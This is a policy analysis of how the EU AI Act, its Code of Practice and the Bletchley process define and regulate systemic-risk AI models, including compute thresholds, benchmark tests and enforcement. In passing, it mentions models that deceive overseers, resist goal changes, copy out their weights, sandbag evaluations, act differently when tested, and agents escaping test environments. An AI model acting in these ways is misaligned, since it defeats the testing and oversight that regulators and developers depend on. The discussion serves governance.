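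The value-chain test suits a flaw that passes from one model into many products. A biological weapon does not spread through software, so it is less obvious how the test applies to one. Presumably it applies because the model's help can spread. If a model can guide someone through designing a pathogen, so can many of the products built on it, unless somebody blocks them from doing so.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions models that lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, escape human control or copy themselves. This list is much wider than the four risks in the Code of Practice. But a recital only helps to interpret the law. A discriminatory model would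 still have to pass the "specific" test in Article 3(65), and it often would not under the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

### From a training run to a classification

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities or because the Commission designates it. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The law presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

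A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, so the company may have to send its notice months before the model exists.

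When the company notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to substantiate its arguments. If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands. If the company sends no notice and the Commission learns of the model some other way, the Commission can still designate it as carrying systemic risk.

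The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must include the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point for the provider. According to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and may close it without taking measures.

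For a designation, the Commission has to consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
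- reach, including the number of registered end-users.

The law presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex does not weight its criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. A companion study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Röttger and Hovy, would give reach a larger role. As CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports, they argue that even a model that is not advanced can become a potential source of societal harm through large-scale use alone.

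The Act addresses the worry about shared dependence mainly by considering a model's reach, but the legal basis for designating a model on reach alone is uncertain. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for "an impact equivalent" to that of a model with high-impact capabilities, while Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities. A provider could well challenge a designation based only on user numbers.

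A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the category through its training compute. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on transparency and copyright, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft and misuse. These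 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and most of the companies use the Code of Practice to meet them.

### The compute test at work

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

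| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The smaller model would cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

The formula covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111, the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model wrote 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this would add

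2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The smaller model's total would be about 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold, although its size and the amount of training text have not changed.

The most familiar problem with a fixed threshold is that training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take only 5 × 10^24 in two years, and would fall below the threshold. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because more companies can afford training runs above 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk then covers models well behind the frontier.

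The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses after its release. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons through 100,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as many and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. These operations do not add to its training total, because Recital 111 counts only compute for activities intended to improve the model before deployment. That includes extra reinforcement learning before release, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

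Hacker and colleagues object that compute is also a poor measure of how deeply society depends on a model. Their objection applies to the Act's aim as much as to its use of compute, since the capability route was never meant to find the most widely used models.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It makes these changes through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also use delegated acts to amend the criteria in Annex XIII and the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year according to the European Commission (2025).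 Only the legislature can change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

### Whether being among the most advanced is enough

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model must be classified as carrying systemic risk if it meets any of the listed conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Taken literally, this means that being among the most advanced models is enough.

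Hacker and colleagues reject the reading that high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as carrying systemic risk. They argue that the model must also meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A model could be among the most advanced and still pose no systemic risk because its safeguards are near-perfect, and they think it would be wrong to classify such a model as systemically risky.

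Article 52 gives them some support, because it lets a provider argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. This right would be pointless if high-impact capabilities were enough to establish systemic risk. Recital 111 supports the literal reading, because it derives systemic risk from "particularly high capabilities" and says that a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present such risks.

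The two passages are consistent if high-impact capabilities create a strong presumption of systemic risk that the provider may try to rebut. The remaining disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. When nobody knows whether a new model's safeguards will hold, the model may avoid classification if the Commission has to show that the risk is real, but it stays classified if the provider has to show that there is no risk. The word "exceptionally" in Article 52 favours putting the burden on the provider. This also makes practical sense, since a provider could hardly prove that its safeguards work without doing much of the testing that Article 55 requires.

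Hacker and colleagues' broader criticism, which still applies after this compromise, is that the Act implies only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm. They point to image models far from the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and to older AI systems in banks that keep failing. They also describe a "moving target problem". Because the Act judges high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, a model can lose its classification when a rival company releases a better one, even if the first model's risks and users stay the same. If progress stalls and many models are about equally good, it becomes unclear which are the "most advanced".

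One proposed remedy is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the test for which models Article 55 covers. The legislature could accept that many models may cause systemic harm and still apply the strictest duties only above a threshold, because a clear threshold is easier to follow and spares small companies. This would probably change little for the largest developers, but it would remove the false suggestion that every model below the threshold is safe. It would also let the Commission defend 10^25 FLOP as a practical choice instead of a scientific boundary.

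### Benchmarks as an alternative to compute

If the law is about capabilities, an alternative is to measure them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method for doing so. Three external experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it is not Commission policy.

The starting point is a set of six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour, and MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming. Reduced versions of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

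Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The method uses this pattern by applying principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The experts interpret that combination as general capability. In an example with more than 30 models and the first four benchmarks, the weights were 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To score a model, the experts multiply each result, written as a fraction, by its weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25.

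The regulator then picks a reference model on the border of the category, and its score becomes the threshold. For illustration they used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, which scored 0.99. A model that got 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score

1.82 + 1.635 + 1.38 + 1.782 − 5.25 ≈ 1.37,

and would have high-impact capabilities. If it did ten percentage points worse on every benchmark, it would score about 0.35 and would not.

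Under the suggested procedure, most weak models would not need the full calculation. The first stage excludes any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second applies cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models take the expensive agent tests. The experts stress that these percentages are illustrative.

Classifying models by benchmark results would catch an efficient model that reached frontier ability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also partly account for reasoning after training, because the models may work through each question step by step. But developers can calculate compute before training starts, whereas benchmarks require a finished model. The two-week notification rule depends on knowing the compute early, so benchmarks would work better as a correction to the compute threshold than as a replacement for it. Article 51(3) already allows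 the Commission to use them this way.

Companies might also try to avoid the duties of Article 55 by training their models to do badly on the chosen tests, or by running the tests in a way that hides what the models can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the company's if the regulator gets a higher score with the same methods. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That should deter cheating on well-known public benchmarks, but unless the regulator published the results, it would do little to deter cheating on the private benchmarks they suggest to keep models from memorising the answers.

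The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. A perfect result on all four gives a score of 4.90, and once several models come close to it, the formula can no longer be used to identify the most advanced one. The experts thought that HumanEval might already have reached that point by May 2025. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and reference model every six months. Each time the regulator raises the threshold, some models drop out of the category without having changed. This problem comes from the legal definition the method follows, which also shifts as the most advanced models improve.

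The experts left open whether their score is suitable for deciding which models carry systemic risk. The score measures general ability, and they warn that coding tests would not help assess biological capabilities.

### ESM3, a protein model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models that design and analyse proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. The three sizes have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, but the larger two are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

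Abilities that help to design vaccines might also help to design a pathogen. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access remains difficult. The danger is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it, and they cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

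A more dangerous successor to ESM3 would raise the same legal problem. A model must be general-purpose before it can carry systemic risk, and the Act does not make clear whether performing a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data has significant generality, which is a reason to include ESM3. Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples of general-purpose models, which is a reason to exclude it.

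The Commission's 2025 guidelines come close to excluding ESM3 from the rules for general-purpose models. Their indicative test for such a model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and does not process or generate human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the rules. They do not bind the courts, and they call for case-by-case assessment, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

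They do think that ESM3 passes the compute part of the test, because they attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens they report, which give only

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The higher compute figure is probably for the version of ESM3 with 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the guidelines' compute test as well as the language test, and the gap in the law is wider than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. Both figures are far below 10^25 FLOP.

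The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a biological model that is not general-purpose, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. That reference may still be useful for a language model that can also work with genes or proteins. The benchmark method would not cover ESM3 either, because ESM3 cannot read the questions. Even a direct measure of generality might not cover it. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models on cognitive abilities such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, where a protein model would probably do badly.

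Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. The Commission could do all of this without the legislature, but it would have to show that a protein model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. They also suggest an amendment that would let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII. This would take longer, but it fits the problem better, because a biological model can be dangerous without being general. Another option is to add such models to the EU's export controls, but these would not stop misuse inside the EU, and none of these measures would recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

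### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the rules on which models count as carrying systemic risk. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) does not amend Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51, 52 or 55, or Annex XIII. The consolidated version of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the same two ways for a model to qualify. The Omnibus restates the procedure for delegated acts, which still includes the power to change the threshold, and revises how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

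The larger changes concern uses of AI. Lawmakers postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban covers one of the harms that Hacker and colleagues wanted the concept of systemic risk to include, and it applies whether or not the model is advanced.

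The hospital's triage system therefore got extra time, but the developer of the frontier model underneath it did not. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce them. The delay does not show that lawmakers had come to see frontier models as the greater danger.

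## Which risks the EU Code of Practice covers and how it is enforced

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the dangers, but does not specify which dangers to look for or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to fill that gap. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), an analysis for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, reports that nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners took part in the process. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

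Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must show it by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

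### From a broad definition to a procedure

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A company starts by writing a safety framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

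Before release, the company also carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training passes a certain amount of compute. After release, it may have to repeat the full assessment if there is a serious incident, the model gets a new tool or its abilities increase sharply.

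Companies must always assess four specified risks. They must also list other possible risks of five broad types, taken from the legal definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then apply the tests in the Code's first appendix to decide which of these other risks are systemic.

Three characteristics are essential, and they are the conditions in Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale. Six more characteristics count towards a finding that a risk is systemic:

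- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

These six have no weights or minimum score, so two careful companies could assess the same risk and disagree.

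Suppose a company is assessing whether its model will discriminate against job applicants. The risk grows with reach, because more applicants are rejected as more employers use the model. But if models from three years ago discriminated just as much, the company can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop considering it. That argument would be much weaker if the new model could infer applicants' ethnicity from their writing far better than older models could.

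### The four specified risks

No company can drop the following four risks at this stage.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. This might happen because the model deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
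- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers.

For CBRN and cyber offence, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they can do. Both criteria compare what people can do with a model to what they could do without it, which fits the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think prevails.

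Samwald and colleagues say they took international approaches into account when they chose the four risks, as the AI Act required. Bengio, who wrote the chapter with eight others, also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

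The company may express its estimate in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. If it puts the yearly chance of a major cyberattack at 1% to 3% and the damage at €100 million to €1 billion, the expected loss is between €1 million and €30 million a year. A thirtyfold range is justified if the evidence is poor, but it does little to help someone decide whether to release the model.

The decision depends on tiers of danger, which the company defines mainly by what the model can do. A company might set three tiers for cyber offence. At the lowest, the model can explain published software flaws. At the next, it can write working attacks on previously unknown flaws, and at the highest it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each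 tier would require and forecast when one of its models will reach the next tier.

The company then adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and the safeguards may fail. If the company sets the limit at completing 50% of the test tasks and the model completes 45%, a margin of ten percentage points would put the model over the limit. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict access, delay the release or withdraw a model that is already on the market.

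The company chooses the 50% and the ten points itself. Samwald and colleagues require it to justify these choices but set no common maximum risk. This is understandable, since nobody can measure these dangers well enough to set one number for all models. But without a common maximum, the Code's strictest rule, the ban on proceeding when the risk is unacceptable, is only as strict as the company's own limits.

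The rules on theft are more concrete. A company must protect its model from attackers including a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company is exempt from these rules if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

### Reports and deadlines

The provider must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the release and include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

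Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
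| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the last row, a company may have to report a serious incident if its model leads to a breach of equality law, even if it decided before release that bias was not a systemic risk.

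Torchio and Goodger argue that regulators could learn of a new danger too late if a company owes them the full main report only at release. They want companies to share interim reports earlier. They go too far in describing the Code as lacking safeguards during development, because the duties to test, mitigate and report incidents cover the whole life of a model. But the delay matters when agents can escape from a test environment, as several did in 2026, because they may then cause harm before any release.

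### Discrimination and democracy in the four versions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft split the list into two tiers and moved discrimination to the lower one. According to Torchio and Goodger, the main tier included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, while the lower tier, called "additional risks for consideration", included risks to infrastructure, fundamental rights and public security.

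The third draft, from March 2025, renamed the lower tier "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Critics saw the new wording as a further demotion and accused the drafters of putting companies' interests before human rights.

Some of the strongest opposition came from politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, who led for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who represented the Council. They told the Commission that they had never intended the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the rules apply to it, but its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk, much as a very large platform must under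 the Digital Services Act. They added that a code of practice cannot narrow a law that the legislature has passed.

Recital 110 supports them because it expressly mentions democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination. The definition in Article 3(65) helps them less. It applies the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to the risk, not to the model, so a provider can apply that test again to each risk after its model has been classified. If the negotiators wanted all large-scale discrimination to count, they worded the definition poorly. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is right.

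On the other side, Torchio and Goodger report that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict rules on risk and copyright and repeatedly threatened not to sign. US officials also tried to influence the talks. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. This is good evidence of pressure for a lighter Code, but it does not show that companies specifically asked for discrimination to be dropped. There was also a respectable argument for a short list, since a very broad definition would burden companies even where their models posed little danger.

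The final text is a compromise. It has no list of optional risks. When a company draws up its candidates, it must draw on a long list of examples:

- major accidents and harm to critical sectors, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and economic security;
- harm to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes;
- the concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images that people did not agree to share.

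This is stronger than "potential consideration". The company must describe in its report how it identified these risks, so the AI Office can question a careless dismissal. But the company may still conclude that none of them is systemic, in which case it does not have to analyze them further.

The final text treats four specified systemic risks more strictly than others. Companies must take these four through the whole procedure and set tiers for them. Any other risk must first qualify as systemic, and even then a company may judge it by another method if tiers are unsuitable. Torchio and Goodger therefore read the text too generously when they welcome it for not distinguishing between systemic risks.

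Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the Code specifies, includes threats to democracy such as a model helping someone deceive millions of voters. The Code covers discrimination, such as a model giving worse answers to one ethnic group, only if the company finds that the harm passes the tests for systemic risk.

The final version also weakens protection for whistleblowers, which had its own measure in the first draft. It now lists a promise not to retaliate as one example of a healthy risk culture, although separate EU law on whistleblowers still applies. The number of commitments for systemic risk fell from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten, but this overstates the loss because a single commitment in the final text can cover several duties.

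### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). The membership has since changed, and by September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed the following signatories.

- **Whole Code (21):** the technology giants Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft; the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha; and twelve others, namely Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.
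- **Safety and Security chapter only:** xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported two weeks before the rules began to apply. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

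The Code's coverage depends more on which companies signed than on how many, because many signatories do not make models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all accepted the safety chapter, so most of the leading American developers have promised to follow the same procedure. Meta declined to sign but is still subject to Article 55. It gives up the easier route to proving compliance and the more lenient approach that the AI Office promised signatories in the first year.

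### Which safeguards experts favour

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether measures like those in the Code work. The Code was still at an early stage at the time. Uuk was also the lead author of the taxonomy of 13 risk categories.

The team collected possible measures from the literature, tested 37 of them with 15 people at a conference in California, and settled on 27. Experts then judged how well each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts came from these areas and from AI safety. They also chose their preferred combinations of up to ten measures.

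Eight measures did well on both counts. The percentages below are the lowest and highest shares of experts who thought each measure effective, depending on the risk.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work | Treatment in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Companies must report serious incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
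| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation required, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Example of good practice |
| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% | No general duty |
| Risk committees, risk officers and similar governance | 59–79% | Required, in flexible form |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Companies set their own limits |
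| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several suggested safeguards |

The Code is close to the experts' preferences on the first three measures, which stood out in the survey. It differs most clearly on who sets the limits. For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of the experts thought it was technically feasible, so technical difficulty does not convincingly explain the Code's weaker parts.

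These are opinions, however, and nobody tested whether any measure reduced harm. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people would know most about what the measures cost. The survey also covered bias but did not treat loss of control or cyber offence as separate risks, so it does not match the Code's list well. Above all, the experts had to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well, and that competent regulators would oversee it.

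### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion.

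The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more credible because 29 August was a Saturday and because Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the requests in detail.

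The Commission sent two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received it, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Much of the first round of enforcement therefore concerned copyright and transparency and had little to do with systemic risk.

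Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined just for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

In November, the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had caused incidents over the summer, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

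The public record up to the start of December 2026 shows requests for information, but no fines under these rules and no orders to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that can survive in court, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. It also means nobody yet knows how the AI Office will react when the limits a company sets for itself seem too generous.

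### Reliance on companies' own declarations

An open letter to EU leaders in November argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about training compute and test results, and they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

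Defenders of the Code can point to several checks. Independent evaluators have to test a model before release, and others must have free access to it afterwards. The AI Office can ask for more samples from any evaluation. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. False answers to a formal request can lead to a fine. Defenders can also argue that any workable system has to begin with the developer's account, because the developer knows its model best.

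These checks have gaps. A company may skip the outside evaluation before release if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company itself compares the models and chooses the evaluators, although they must be independent of it. The AI Office can check a technical claim only if it has staff who can repeat the test. In 2025, Torchio and Goodger urged the office to hire more technical staff, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees.

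Training compute is probably the easiest claim to verify, because a long training run leaves bills and electricity records. Test results are harder to verify, because an inspector would need the model without its safeguards, the company's test set-up and several weeks, and the model might behave differently if it detected the test. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to order such an evaluation, and ordering one for a single frontier model would be a better response to the letter than another round of questions.

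## Bletchley, Seoul and the International AI Safety Report

All four risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice have forerunners in the declaration that governments agreed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, seven months before the EU adopted the AI Act. Over the next fifteen months, heads of government gave frontier risk more attention than ever before. They persuaded companies to say in advance when they would stop developing or deploying a model, and asked scientists to assess the evidence on AI risks.

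### What 28 countries agreed at Bletchley

Britain convened the Bletchley summit to plan the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries as participants, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

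The Bletchley Declaration begins with the use of AI in housing, employment, health care and justice. The governments agreed that fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight, among other matters, needed attention, and they noted the danger of deceptive content. The declaration then turns to the "particular safety risks" of frontier models, which it divides into intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

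The Bletchley definition of the frontier covers nearly the same general-purpose models as the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", but it also includes specialised AI that could cause harm. A protein model such as ESM3, which probably falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, could meet the Bletchley definition if its abilities were dangerous enough.

The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk. Each would also develop its own policies to deal with that risk, including tests and more transparency from developers. They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

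The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration did not agree on any limit to what a model may do or on a common test, and they placed no legal duty on any company. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Each country kept the right to set its own rules, and all of them recognised the value of a "pro-innovation" approach.

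The text was weak, which is probably part of the reason so many governments could sign it. But by signing it, the United States and China publicly accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm.

A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul.

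### The companies' promise at Seoul

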